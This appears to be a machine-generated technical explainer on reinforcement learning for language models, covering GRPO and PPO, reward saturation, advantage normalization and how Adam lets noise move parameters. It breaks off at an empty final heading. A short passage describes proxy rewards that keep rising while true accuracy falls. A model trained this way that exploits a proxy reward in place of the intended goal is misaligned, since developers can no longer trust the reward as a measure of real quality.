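# What a policy drifts toward once the reward signal is exhausted

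## How a policy is trained on rewards, and how the signal runs out

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scorer gives each one a number, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely. Supervised training instead teaches the model to reproduce examples of good outputs that people supply. Developers of language models use reinforcement learning after the initial training on text, mostly in two forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a program that checks a final answer against a key or runs code against tests.

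The model being trained is the *policy*, a probability distribution π(y | x) over outputs y given a prompt x. The score is called a *proxy reward* because it stands in for what the designers want. For example, they may want sound reasoning but only be able to compute whether the last line matches the answer key.

A policy learns only from differences between the scores its outputs receive. Once it solves nearly all its training problems, its outputs earn nearly the same score, and comparing them gives little information about how to improve them. This state is called *saturation*, and the algorithm does not stop the run when the policy reaches it.

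### Sampling, scoring, updating

According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one round of training follows the same outline in all the common algorithms. The policy receives a batch of prompts and generates outputs by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The scorer gives each output a reward. The optimizer then adjusts the model's parameters slightly, and the next round begins with the adjusted policy. A run repeats this for thousands or even millions of batches. In *DeepSeekMath*, for example, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) used about 144,000 mathematics questions, sampled 64 outputs for each, and updated the policy once after every round of sampling.

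The adjustment follows the policy gradient:

g = E[ (r(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

E is the average over prompts and over outputs that the policy samples. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes output y more likely. The bracket sets the size and sign of the step in that direction. It contains the reward r minus a *baseline* b, which is usually an estimate of the average reward on that prompt. This difference is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the output did than the baseline. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely.

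Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces how much the gradient estimate varies from batch to batch, without changing its average. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the average of ∇ log π(y | x) over the policy's own outputs is zero. Multiplying that average by a constant baseline still gives zero.

The same algebra explains saturation. If every output to a prompt earns the same reward, the reward is a constant c and the expected gradient is zero, whether c is full marks or no marks. This expectation is an average over infinitely many samples. With eight samples and no baseline, the eight directions would not cancel exactly, and the update would be c times a random remainder. Subtracting a baseline equal to c makes the update exactly zero.

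### PPO, GRPO and three measures of a policy

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Sampling takes a lot of compute, so developers want to take several gradient steps on each batch, but repeated steps on old samples can move the policy much too far. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between an action's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that generated the batch, and clips this ratio to the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, with ε commonly 0.2. With that setting, if a token had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage, its gradient raises the probability until it reaches 0.12 and then becomes zero. If the advantage is negative, the cut-off is 0.08. Clipping removes the incentive to go further but doesn't prevent it, since updates for other tokens can still push this one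 past the limit. PPO usually also trains a value model, another network that predicts the reward still to come, and uses it as the baseline.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from Shao and colleagues, keeps PPO's clipped ratio but does without the value model. It samples a group of outputs to the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. If seven of eight answers are right (reward 1) and one is wrong (reward 0), the average is 0.875, so each right answer gets an advantage of +0.125 and the wrong one gets −0.875, equal in size to the other seven combined. Standard GRPO then divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

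Both algorithms often keep the policy close to a *reference policy*, a frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the one from which reinforcement learning started. Distance from the reference is measured by the *KL divergence*, which is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over outputs sampled from the current policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy favours outputs that the reference would rarely produce. RLHF with PPO traditionally subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO puts it directly into the loss with a coefficient β. The reference policy is different from the "old" policy in PPO's ratio, which is refreshed with every batch. According to Lambert, many training setups for reasoning models now omit the KL penalty.

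*Policy entropy* measures how spread out the policy's choices are, without comparing them to another model's. It is the average of −log π over the policy's own choices. A policy choosing evenly between two options has an entropy of 0.69 (in natural-log units). If the probability of one option rises to 98%, entropy falls to 0.10, and the KL divergence from the even starting point is 0.60. When entropy is low, outputs are nearly deterministic, so the scorer has fewer different outputs to compare.

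### Equal scores, noise, and a wrong ranking

People speak of a reward signal "running out" in three quite different situations.

The simplest way for the signal to run out is for all the sampled outputs to get the same score. Every advantage in the group is then zero, and *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward-driven part of the GRPO gradient is also exactly zero, which leaves only the KL penalty, if there is one. Such groups are common. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer each of 37,970 mathematics problems eight times before any reinforcement learning on them. On 51.4% of the problems, the eight answers were either all right or all wrong.

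Those two extremes give the same zero gradient for opposite reasons. On a problem the policy cannot solve, there is no success to reinforce. Saturation is the other extreme, where every answer is correct. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) measured its extent in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*. They sampled 128 answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for each of the 7,500 training questions in MATH, a standard set of competition problems. All 128 answers were correct for 2,455 questions, and between one and seven were wrong for another 2,147.

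The signal also runs out when scores differ only because of the scorer's errors. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this. Let TPR be the probability that the scorer passes a correct output, and FPR the probability that it passes an incorrect one. The difference J = TPR − FPR determines the average direction of training. When J is positive, the policy improves, though more slowly if the scorer is poor. When J is zero, correct and incorrect outputs pass equally often, so the expected gradient is zero.

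The signal vanishes only on average. When rewards are assigned by coin toss, the groups still contain a mix of ones and zeros, so the advantages are not zero and every batch changes the policy. The result is *neutral drift*, which is random change with no preferred direction on average. Someone monitoring only the size of the updates would not notice the problem.

Noise alone is a much milder condition. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) corrupted test results in training for code generation. At a 15% noise rate the best accuracy was 0.816, against 0.814 for the clean baseline, and performance fell substantially only at 40% and above. At 50% the test results carried no information on average, but the policy could still learn from the reward's penalties for bad formatting, which were not corrupted. Similarly, under saturation, when one component of a reward stops distinguishing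 between outputs, the update follows the components that still do.

A good scorer can also come to supply only noise as the policy improves. Suppose a scorer fails every wrong answer and 2% of right ones, giving a J of 0.98. Its rewards are very useful while the policy makes many mistakes. Once the policy is always right, the scorer still fails 2% of its outputs, and every difference in reward comes from a scoring error. In Rad and colleagues' formulas, if the scorer rejects some correct outputs, the variance of the reward settles at a positive value as the policy's mistakes disappear. From the rewards alone, one can't tell this policy from one that gets 2% of its answers wrong under a perfect scorer.

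A proxy can also keep ranking outputs consistently, but in an order that no longer tracks the goal. When the proxy keeps rising as true quality falls, this is usually called *overoptimization*. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed training runs, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The reward still provided a usable gradient. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that such failures arise mainly from errors among the highest-scoring outputs. A reward model may reliably separate bad answers from decent ones and still misjudge which of two excellent-looking answers is better, and these misjudgements matter more as training pushes the policy towards high scores.

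The reward signal is exhausted in the strict sense only when scores are equal or differ purely by noise. A wrong ranking is still a signal, and often a strong one. These cases are easy to confuse because in each of them true performance stops improving late in a run while training continues. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) helps distinguish them by treating a reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores as separate properties. Accuracy is how well the scores agree with the true reward, while variance is how widely they spread over a particular policy's outputs, which determines the size of the training gradient. A perfectly accurate reward model with low variance therefore gives almost no gradient, whereas an inaccurate one with high variance gives a large gradient toward the wrong outputs. Since the same reward model can produce high variance for one policy and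 low variance for another, saturation depends on the combination of policy, prompts and scorer, not on the scorer alone.

Harder prompts can bring back differences between scores, but they don't correct a scorer that ranks the outputs incorrectly.

### A solve rate of 0.98

A simple example shows how saturation affects the gradient. A perfect scorer gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The policy's *solve rate* p, the probability that its output earns the reward, is 0.98, and GRPO samples outputs in groups of eight.

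A group is uninformative if all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, which happens with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. At p = 0.98, this is about 0.851, so only about 15% of groups contain any difference in reward. About 14% of groups contain a single failure, and about 1% contain two or more. At p = 0.5, more than 99% of groups are informative.

The expected gradient shrinks as well. Collapse the policy to two possible outcomes, right and wrong, with one parameter z (a logit) controlling the odds. For a right answer the advantage is 1 − p and the gradient of its log-probability is also 1 − p. For a wrong one both are −p. Weighting each by how often it occurs gives

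p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

At p = 0.98, p(1 − p) is 0.0196, compared with 0.25 at p = 0.5, a drop by a factor of nearly 13. (In GRPO the group average includes each output's own reward, which multiplies both figures by 7/8 and leaves their ratio unchanged.) Change in the solve rate slows even more, because a small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times that amount. The factor therefore enters twice, as in the equation of motion that Rad and colleagues derive.

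| Solve rate p | Groups of 8 with any difference | Expected gradient weight p(1 − p) | Speed of improvement, relative to p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 99% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 57% | 0.09 | about 1/8 |
| 0.98 | 15% | 0.0196 | about 1/160 |
| 0.99 | 8% | 0.0099 | about 1/640 |

An unnormalized gradient would therefore shrink on its own as the failure rate approaches zero. With a fixed step size, each halving of the failure rate would then take about twice as long as the one before.

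The signal also fades in language models, which have many more than two possible outputs. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that the size of the expected gradient for a prompt is at most proportional to the standard deviation of the prompt's reward, raised to the power 2/3. For binary rewards, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), or 0.14 at a solve rate of 0.98. As it approaches zero, so does the expected gradient, whatever the average reward. The same conclusion holds for PPO at the start of each round of updates, before the policy has moved away from the one that produced the samples. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves a similar bound for GRPO with binary rewards and no KL penalty, where the largest possible signal comes from groups with equal numbers of successes and failures.

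Razin and colleagues were concerned with the opposite case, in which a model scores uniformly badly on a prompt and cannot start improving. In their experiments, training had limited effect on the rewards for such prompts. Kim and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the worked example. They trained their model on the 2,147 questions it already answered almost perfectly, using Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks went from 40.6% to 40.7%. Training on the same number of questions that the model solved about half the time raised it to 44.0%.

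The nearly solved questions were still useful for training, but the useful comparisons were too rare for ordinary sampling to find. When Kim and colleagues had the model continue from the opening portions of its own rare wrong answers, failures became frequent again, and the same questions yielded 44.5%.

The model may still have changed while its benchmark average stayed flat at 40.7%. That average measures only accuracy, and a policy can change its style, the length of its answers, its usual solution method or its behaviour on unrelated prompts without affecting it.

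There is good reason to expect this kind of movement, because the reward is only one part of the update. In GRPO as Shao and colleagues defined it, the weight on a token's gradient before clipping is the advantage plus β(π_ref/π − 1), where π_ref and π are the probabilities that the reference and current policies give to that token. When the advantage is zero, the KL term still pulls the policy back towards the reference. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined this case using MATH problems on which all the sampled answers had scored the same, and reports that the KL term, rather than the reward, dominated the updates.

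The calculation above also left out two standard parts of training that counteract the fading signal. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages in groups where rewards barely differ, and Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales the gradient of the whole batch. Sampling and scoring errors add random noise to the updates.

Some of a saturated policy's movement is noise, which has no direction on average. Some comes from a bias in the training method, and its direction is not determined by the reward. Where the proxy reward still ranks outputs wrongly, it also moves the policy away from the goal. These kinds of movement can look alike on a training curve, but they call for different responses.

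## Advantage normalization when rewards barely differ

The gradient fades near a perfect score. Many training programs counteract this with *advantage normalization*, which divides the advantages by their standard deviation before the update, so that they have a standard size however small the reward differences are.

### Group and batch normalization

Standard GRPO normalizes within the group of outputs to a single prompt:

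A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

The constant ε prevents division by zero. Its default value is 10⁻⁶ in the training software used for *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), a study of language-model agents.

Take again the group of eight with one failure, whose advantages before division are +0.125 for each right answer and −0.875 for the wrong one. The squares of these eight numbers average 0.109, which makes the standard deviation 0.331. Dividing by it gives +0.38 and −2.65. (Some software averages the squares over seven instead of eight, the convention in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), and gets +0.35 and −2.47.)

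If all the rewards in a group are equal, each reward minus the group mean is zero, and dividing by the standard deviation plus ε still gives zero. When the rewards are nearly equal, normalization amplifies the small differences between them. *TRiMS* (2026), which presents a method for shortening a model's reasoning, notes that the squared advantages in any mixed group of right and wrong answers add up to the group size. A group with one failure in eight therefore has the same total as a group split four to four, although before division its total is less than half that of the evenly split group.

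PPO implementations usually normalize over a whole batch, which contains outputs to many prompts:

Ã = (Â − mean(Â)) / (std(Â) + ε)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, gives the practical reason for normalizing advantages, which is that very large ones make an update too aggressive and very small ones can make it vanish. One version of *REINFORCE++* (2025) uses a hybrid method that subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, for example four outputs for each of 256 prompts.

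A batch-wide divisor treats all prompts alike, but it shrinks as the batch becomes saturated. For the same group with one failure, the possible advantages are:

| Divisor | Each right answer | The wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| Standard deviation of the group (0.33) | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Standard deviation of a batch with 50% right answers (0.50) | +0.25 | −1.75 |
| Standard deviation of a batch with 98% right answers (0.14) | +0.89 | −6.25 |

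The batch divisor magnifies reward differences less than the group divisor early in training, but it magnifies a lone failure more once the policy solves nearly every problem.

### From p(1 − p) to its square root

In the two-outcome model, the expected gradient had a weight of p(1 − p). Dividing by the reward's standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), leaves a weight of √(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.98 the weight rises about sevenfold, from 0.0196 to 0.14, while at p = 0.5 it only doubles. With normalization, the solve rate therefore improves about 46 times more slowly at p = 0.98 than at p = 0.5, instead of 160 times.

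These figures assume very large groups. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what happens in groups of the size that developers use. If k of G answers are right, the GRPO update for that prompt is exactly

g = σ · (s₊ − s₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

Here s₊ is the average direction that makes the right answers more likely, and s₋ is the corresponding average for the wrong answers. The length of the update is proportional to the group's standard deviation σ, whereas without the division by σ it would be proportional to σ².

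In a group of eight, the smallest nonzero σ is 0.33, so dividing by σ can enlarge an update at most threefold. Averaged over groups at p = 0.98, Bay and Yearick's formula gives an amplification of about 2.9, not seven. The relative effect is smaller still, because the update from an evenly split group also doubles. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that in groups of eight, normalization can raise the weight of one mixed group relative to another by a factor of at most 1.5. With normalization, the slowdown at p = 0.98 falls from 160-fold to roughly 120-fold.

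With right-or-wrong rewards and small groups, group normalization slows the fading of the training signal but doesn't stop it. Each time the failure rate halves again, roughly half as many groups contain a failure, and the rest contribute nothing. The groups that still contribute may be the least reliable. If a policy is always right, a lone failure in a group is a scoring error, and the correct answer that was marked wrong gets an advantage of −2.65.

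### Scores that differ by a thousandth

Continuous scores remove the limit on amplification. Suppose a reward model gives seven answers a score of 0.900 and the eighth 0.899. The deviations from the mean are +0.000125 and −0.000875, and the standard deviation is 0.00033. The normalized advantages are +0.38 and −2.65, the same as when the scores were 1 and 0, apart from a 0.3% reduction due to ε. ε makes little difference until the standard deviation falls to around a millionth.

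*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in groups of two, normalization keeps only the sign of the reward difference, so the higher-scoring output gets +1 and the other gets −1, however small the difference.

A reward model seldom gives two different texts exactly the same score, so a group of equally good answers normally still produces a full-sized update. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each score as true quality plus noise. The variance of the scores is then approximately the sum of their variances, and normalization sets this total to 1. Suppose true quality initially has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise 0.1, so that noise makes up about 1% of the variance. If the policy improves until the standard deviation of true quality falls to 0.01, noise makes up about 99%, yet the normalized advantages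 are as large as before. Without normalization, they would be about a tenth of their original size, and the policy would still drift, but in smaller steps.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given prompt, the mean squared error of the normalized gradient estimate has a lower bound proportional to the noise variance divided by the reward variance. The bound is zero when rewards are noiseless, so small reward differences raise it only when rewards are noisy.

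The divisor, a group's standard deviation, can also be unstable when it is close to zero, because even a small change in it is then proportionally large. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports occasional sharp spikes in the gradient for this reason and proposes a remedy that includes a lower bound on the divisor.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* tests this directly by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on reward-model scores, with and without the division. Removing the division raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another model compares answers, from 57.0% to 61.2%. On creative-writing prompts from a second benchmark, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. The number of distinct answers among several samples rose slightly, from 2.08 to 2.28. On mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference.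 The noise explanation predicts this contrast, but the experiment did not measure how much of the reward model's variance was noise.

A small secondary reward creates a similar problem without any noise. Suppose eight answers all earn 1 for correctness, plus a bonus of up to 0.01 for brevity. Subtracting the mean cancels the correctness reward, and dividing by the standard deviation scales the small differences in brevity up to the normal size of advantages. Halving the bonus would leave the advantages unchanged. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* analyses the opposite case, in which every attempt fails and an auxiliary reward for accurate predictions determines the advantages. The auxiliary reward stops affecting them only when every attempt in the group receives the same amount of it. In both cases, a term that the designers meant to be minor pushes the policy in a consistent direction.

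Normalization amplifies the remaining reward differences, whatever their source. If they are random, it increases neutral drift. If they arise because the reward model consistently scores, for example, longer answers higher, it strengthens the push toward longer answers.

### A value model close to a perfect score

In PPO, the baseline comes from a value model, so the model's errors carry into the advantages. Suppose four answers are all correct and earn 1, and the value model had predicted 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. The raw advantages are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Batch normalization subtracts their mean, 0.025, and divides by their standard deviation, 0.011, giving −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. These differences come entirely from the value model's errors, and they cause the update to make two of the correct answers less likely.

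In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) studied this situation with an experiment designed to reach saturation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, for 1,500 iterations of 1,024 outputs each. A sound method should reach nearly 100% reward on a set this small. They used AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, as a held-out test and averaged accuracy over 32 answers to each problem.

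They changed the training recipe one part at a time. Before testing normalization, they had replaced PPO's clipping with DPPO (which limits how much each sampled token's probability can change), restricted the value model's predictions to the range of possible rewards, and trained that model on final outcomes. The comparison therefore concerns normalization in an otherwise stable recipe.

Training reward was similar with and without batch normalization of advantages. With normalization, the range of advantages grew as the policy fitted the training set. Without it, the range stayed small and stable, and accuracy on AIME 2025 was higher. Qi and colleagues argue that advantages should shrink near the optimum so that updates approach zero, and that dividing by a shrinking standard deviation prevents this.

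Normalized advantages always have a standard deviation of 1, but the most extreme values can grow as failures become rarer. If a policy succeeds 98% of the time and the value model predicts exactly that, a failure gets a normalized advantage of −7. At a success rate of 99.8%, it gets about −22, so each failure has more weight in the update.

The better held-out score is not enough to identify which part of the enlarged update had been hurting performance. Some of the update came from error in the value model. Some probably came from the policy's real remaining mistakes on a small set of problems, and fitting those ever more closely is ordinary overfitting.

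Qi and colleagues repeated the test on about 40,300 problems, starting from a successful run in which the value model could see the reference answers. When they restored batch normalization, the advantages again grew during training, but less than on the small set. Leaving it out brought only modest gains, which they suggest was because training had not fully converged. That fits the idea that normalization does harm near saturation, but the earlier experiment also used a smaller training set, which makes overfitting easier.

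### Easy and hard training data

In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied problem difficulty while keeping the training set at 5,000 problems. The easy set came from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, and the easiest level of MATH. The hard set came from DeepMath-103k, with harder problems more likely to be chosen. The researchers trained Qwen3 base models with eight answers per prompt and 1,024 answers per batch, and compared batch normalization with a version that only subtracted the mean.

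On the easy data, the policy quickly settled into consistent behaviour and the standard deviation of the rewards became small. Removing the division by that standard deviation made training more stable and effective. On the hard data, rewards remained varied and training performed similarly with and without the division. Unlike Qi and colleagues' experiment, this one used no value model, so errors in a value model cannot explain the result.

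Liu, Liu and colleagues then compared the two divisors, subtracting the group's mean in both cases. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked clearly better than dividing by the group's, which they attribute to smaller gradients and less excessive updates. This does not quite fit their finding that the batch divisor becomes too small on easy data. The explanation holds while a batch contains problems of varied difficulty, but when nearly every answer in the batch is right, the batch divisor gives larger advantages than the group divisor, as the last row of the table shows.

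### When the weights stop cancelling

The gradient can also push the policy in a direction unrelated to which answers were right. Many answers to a prompt begin with the same words. Since a group's advantages add up to zero, an opening shared by every answer should receive no net push. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that this cancellation generally fails when the algorithm gives the answers unequal weights.

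Standard GRPO divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. Suppose seven right answers have 100 tokens each, one wrong answer has 200, and all eight share the same opening. After normalization, the right answers push the opening up by 7 × 0.38/100, or 0.026, and the wrong answer pushes it down by 2.65/200, or 0.013, so the opening becomes more likely. If the wrong answer had only 50 tokens, the opening would become less likely.

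In this example, dividing by the group's standard deviation triples the bias but does not cause it, since the divisor is the same for all eight answers. Unlike neutral drift, this kind of bias can build up over many batches if right and wrong answers keep differing in length.

Fontana and colleagues also prove two results about AdamW, a widely used variant of the Adam optimizer. Its momentum can carry a policy past the clipping limit. Without a KL penalty, AdamW also makes training insensitive to rescaling all rewards by a constant, provided the optimizer's own ε is negligible.

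### The case for normalization, and Dr. GRPO's reply

The simplest argument for normalization is that developers needn't adjust the step size for each new reward, since scores from 0 to 1 and scores from 0 to 100 produce the same advantages. Fontana and colleagues' result on rescaling weakens this argument, because AdamW already provides much of the same invariance. It also means that updates may not shrink even without normalization, because Adam's rescaling can have the same effect. With a KL penalty, though, the scale of the advantages does matter, and normalization keeps the reward term large relative to the penalty even when rewards barely differ.

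Ge and colleagues prove that the curvature of a prompt's objective (how quickly its gradient changes as the parameters move) is at most proportional to the variance of its reward. Longer steps are safe where curvature is low, and dividing by the standard deviation gives low-variance prompts longer steps. They derive a better convergence bound for GRPO than for the unnormalized method, assuming exact gradients, a simplified policy, a single correct output per prompt, and prompts whose gradients do not interfere with one another. Because exact gradients have no sampling noise, the theorem does not cover the main danger at saturation, which is that normalization magnifies this noise.

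Their experiments support normalization while prompts still differ in difficulty. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and three random seeds, final accuracy on the harder part of GSM8K was 87.1% with group normalization, 85.3% with a batch-wide divisor and 84.2% without division. The gap opened mainly between iterations 100 and 300, once some prompts had become much easier than others. A 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve 68% of its training problems did not benefit. It finished at 85.9% with group normalization, 85.4% with the batch-wide divisor and 86.1% without division, and these differences were well within the variation between seeds.

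Normalization can also speed up learning on hard prompts. A prompt with a 2% solve rate has the same reward variance as one with a 98% solve rate, so the division boosts both equally. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable parameter, for 150 steps in groups of eight. The hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average solve rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. The simulated scorer was perfect, and learning one prompt had no effect on the others. In a language model, prompts share parameters, so extra weight on one can change the policy's behaviour on the rest.

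*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument against group normalization. It calls the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a *question-level difficulty bias*, and points out that a divisor computed over a whole batch avoids this bias. Its algorithm, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation or by answer length. The expected gradient then follows that of the average solve rate, which is the objective the designers intended.

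Bay and Yearick show that, in large groups, standard GRPO optimizes the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p, where p is a prompt's solve rate. Both averages are highest when every prompt is solved, so the bias doesn't change the ideal end point, but it does change how training weights prompts along the way. A small gain in solve rate counts more than twice as much on a prompt at 95% as the same gain on one at 50%.

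The Dr. GRPO experiments provide less insight into the effect of dividing by the standard deviation than the argument does, because Liu, Chen and colleagues removed that division and the division by response length at the same time. The main benefit they report is that wrong answers became much shorter, which they attribute to removing the length term.

Comparisons that changed only the normalization have often found little difference. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested group normalization, batch normalization and no normalization on an 8-billion-parameter model and found similar performance. They chose batch normalization because it did marginally better, and concluded that such choices mostly affect how efficiently a run uses compute rather than how good the policy eventually becomes. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's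 report on its reasoning model, likewise found no significant difference among the three in evaluation results or in how quickly answers grew longer.

These results are compatible with the harm Qi and colleagues observed. Khatri and colleagues used mathematics problems with checkable answers, where a small group limits the amplification. Even their best recipe was approaching a pass rate of only about 0.61 on held-out problems from the same collection, so training on the collection as a whole was still far from saturation.

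## What Adam does with gradients that are mostly noise

As a policy approaches a perfect score, the gradient from its rewards shrinks. Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each parameter by a learning rate times its gradient, the updates would shrink in proportion. Most developers instead use Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. Small gradients, even those that are only noise, then move the policy almost as far as large ones.

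### Adam's update

Kyo (2026), in *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε*, gives the rule for a single parameter w with gradient g_t at step t. Adam keeps two running averages,

m_t = β₁ · m_(t−1) + (1 − β₁) · g_t

v_t = β₂ · v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂) · g_t²

and uses them to move the parameter:

w_t = w_(t−1) − α · m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)

Here α is the learning rate and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and this correction becomes negligible as the run goes on. The first average provides momentum, since past gradients continue to affect the update. With the usual β₁ of 0.9, it covers roughly the last 10 gradients. Common values of β₂ run from 0.95 to 0.999, so the second average covers roughly the last 20 to 1,000.

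Multiplying every gradient by a constant multiplies both m and √v by that constant, which then cancels. Only ε stays the same. For a steady gradient, the steps are:

| Gradient | Adam step, ε = 10⁻⁸ | Adam step, ε = 10⁻¹⁵ | SGD step, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 α | 1.00 α | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.99 α | 1.00 α | 1/100 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.50 α | 1.00 α | 1/10,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01 α | 1.00 α | 1/1,000,000 |

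### How far noise moves a parameter

Suppose a parameter's gradients are pure noise, independent across steps, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The denominator √v settles near σ. Each gradient enters m with a weight of 1 − β₁, which shrinks by a factor of β₁ on each later step. These weights add up to 1, so a gradient g moves the parameter by about α · g/σ in total. After T steps, the parameter has made T independent moves, each typically about α in size, and their sum is typically about α√T.

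Under Adam, the parameter ends up about 32 learning rates from where it started after 1,000 steps, whether the noise is large or a thousand times smaller. A steady gradient would have moved it 1,000 learning rates. Under SGD, noise with standard deviation σ would move it by the learning rate times σ√T over T steps, so a hundredfold drop in noise would reduce the distance a hundredfold.

Khatri and colleagues' longest run on an 8-billion-parameter model lasted 7,400 steps, and their recipe uses a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. At those settings, pure noise would move a parameter by about 86 times the learning rate, or 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is 0.2% of a parameter whose value is 0.02. Lowering the learning rate late in the run would reduce this movement.

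Real gradients usually also contain some signal. If the average gradient is a small fraction ρ of the noise, then over T steps the signal moves the parameter by about αρT and the noise moves it by about α√T. The signal overtakes the noise after 1/ρ² steps, which is 400 steps for ρ = 0.05 and 10,000 steps for ρ = 0.01.

Saturation reduces ρ. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that the gradient of an output sums contributions from thousands of tokens, most of which are unrelated to the reward. If these tokens supply most of the noise, and all prompts have a similar solve rate p, the standard deviation of the noise is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). The expected gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), so the ratio of expected gradient to noise is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), the same factor that advantage normalization produces in very large groups. As p rises from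 0.5 to 0.98, the part of Adam's step that improves the policy therefore shrinks by a factor of 3.6, while the random part doesn't shrink.

The random walk assumes that nothing pushes the parameter back. If its drift starts to cause wrong answers, rewards differ again and training corrects the drift. The calculation therefore applies to changes that don't affect the reward, such as many changes of style.

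### When epsilon stops the movement

Once √v falls well below ε, the step is close to α · m/ε. This is SGD with momentum and a learning rate of α/ε, so smaller gradients again mean smaller steps. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) describes the same shift towards SGD-like behaviour. In its experiments on ordinary text, raising ε to 10⁻⁴ made the loss clearly worse.

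The default ε in PyTorch, a common training library, is 10⁻⁸. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean √v of 8.8 × 10⁻⁸ at step 50 of a reinforcement learning run on Qwen3-1.7B. Adam's correction for v starting at zero would raise this to about 4 × 10⁻⁷, so gradients would have to shrink about 40-fold before the typical √v reached ε. In the estimate above, raising the solve rate from 0.5 to 0.98 reduces the noise only 3.6-fold.

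Some parameters reach the threshold much earlier than others. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) found that with ε at 10⁻⁶, between 38% and 63% of the entries in a language model's output layer had √v at or below ε. The share was not negligible even at 10⁻⁸.

Older work on reinforcement learning used a larger ε than supervised learning did, according to *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023). Some recent recipes for language models use a very small one. Khatri and colleagues set ε to 10⁻¹⁵ to avoid swamping very small gradients. According to a summary of *MiniMax-M1*, a technical report on a reasoning model, gradients in that model's training ranged from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ and correlated only weakly between steps. Training sometimes failed to converge with β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, which its developers avoided by using β₂ = 0.95 and ε = 10⁻¹⁵. A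 tiny ε lets parameters with tiny gradients learn, but it also removes the limit on how far noise can move them.

It is hard to predict how much a larger ε would reduce parameter movement in a real run. Kyo trained a small transformer on ordinary text and tracked the output-layer parameters of one rare token. To predict the effect of raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, Kyo recalculated the low-ε run's steps with the larger ε. In the actual high-ε runs, the parameters moved 8.9 to 11.4 times as far as predicted. The recalculation reused the low-ε run's gradients, but in a real run the gradients depend on the earlier steps.

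### Gradients that stop and return

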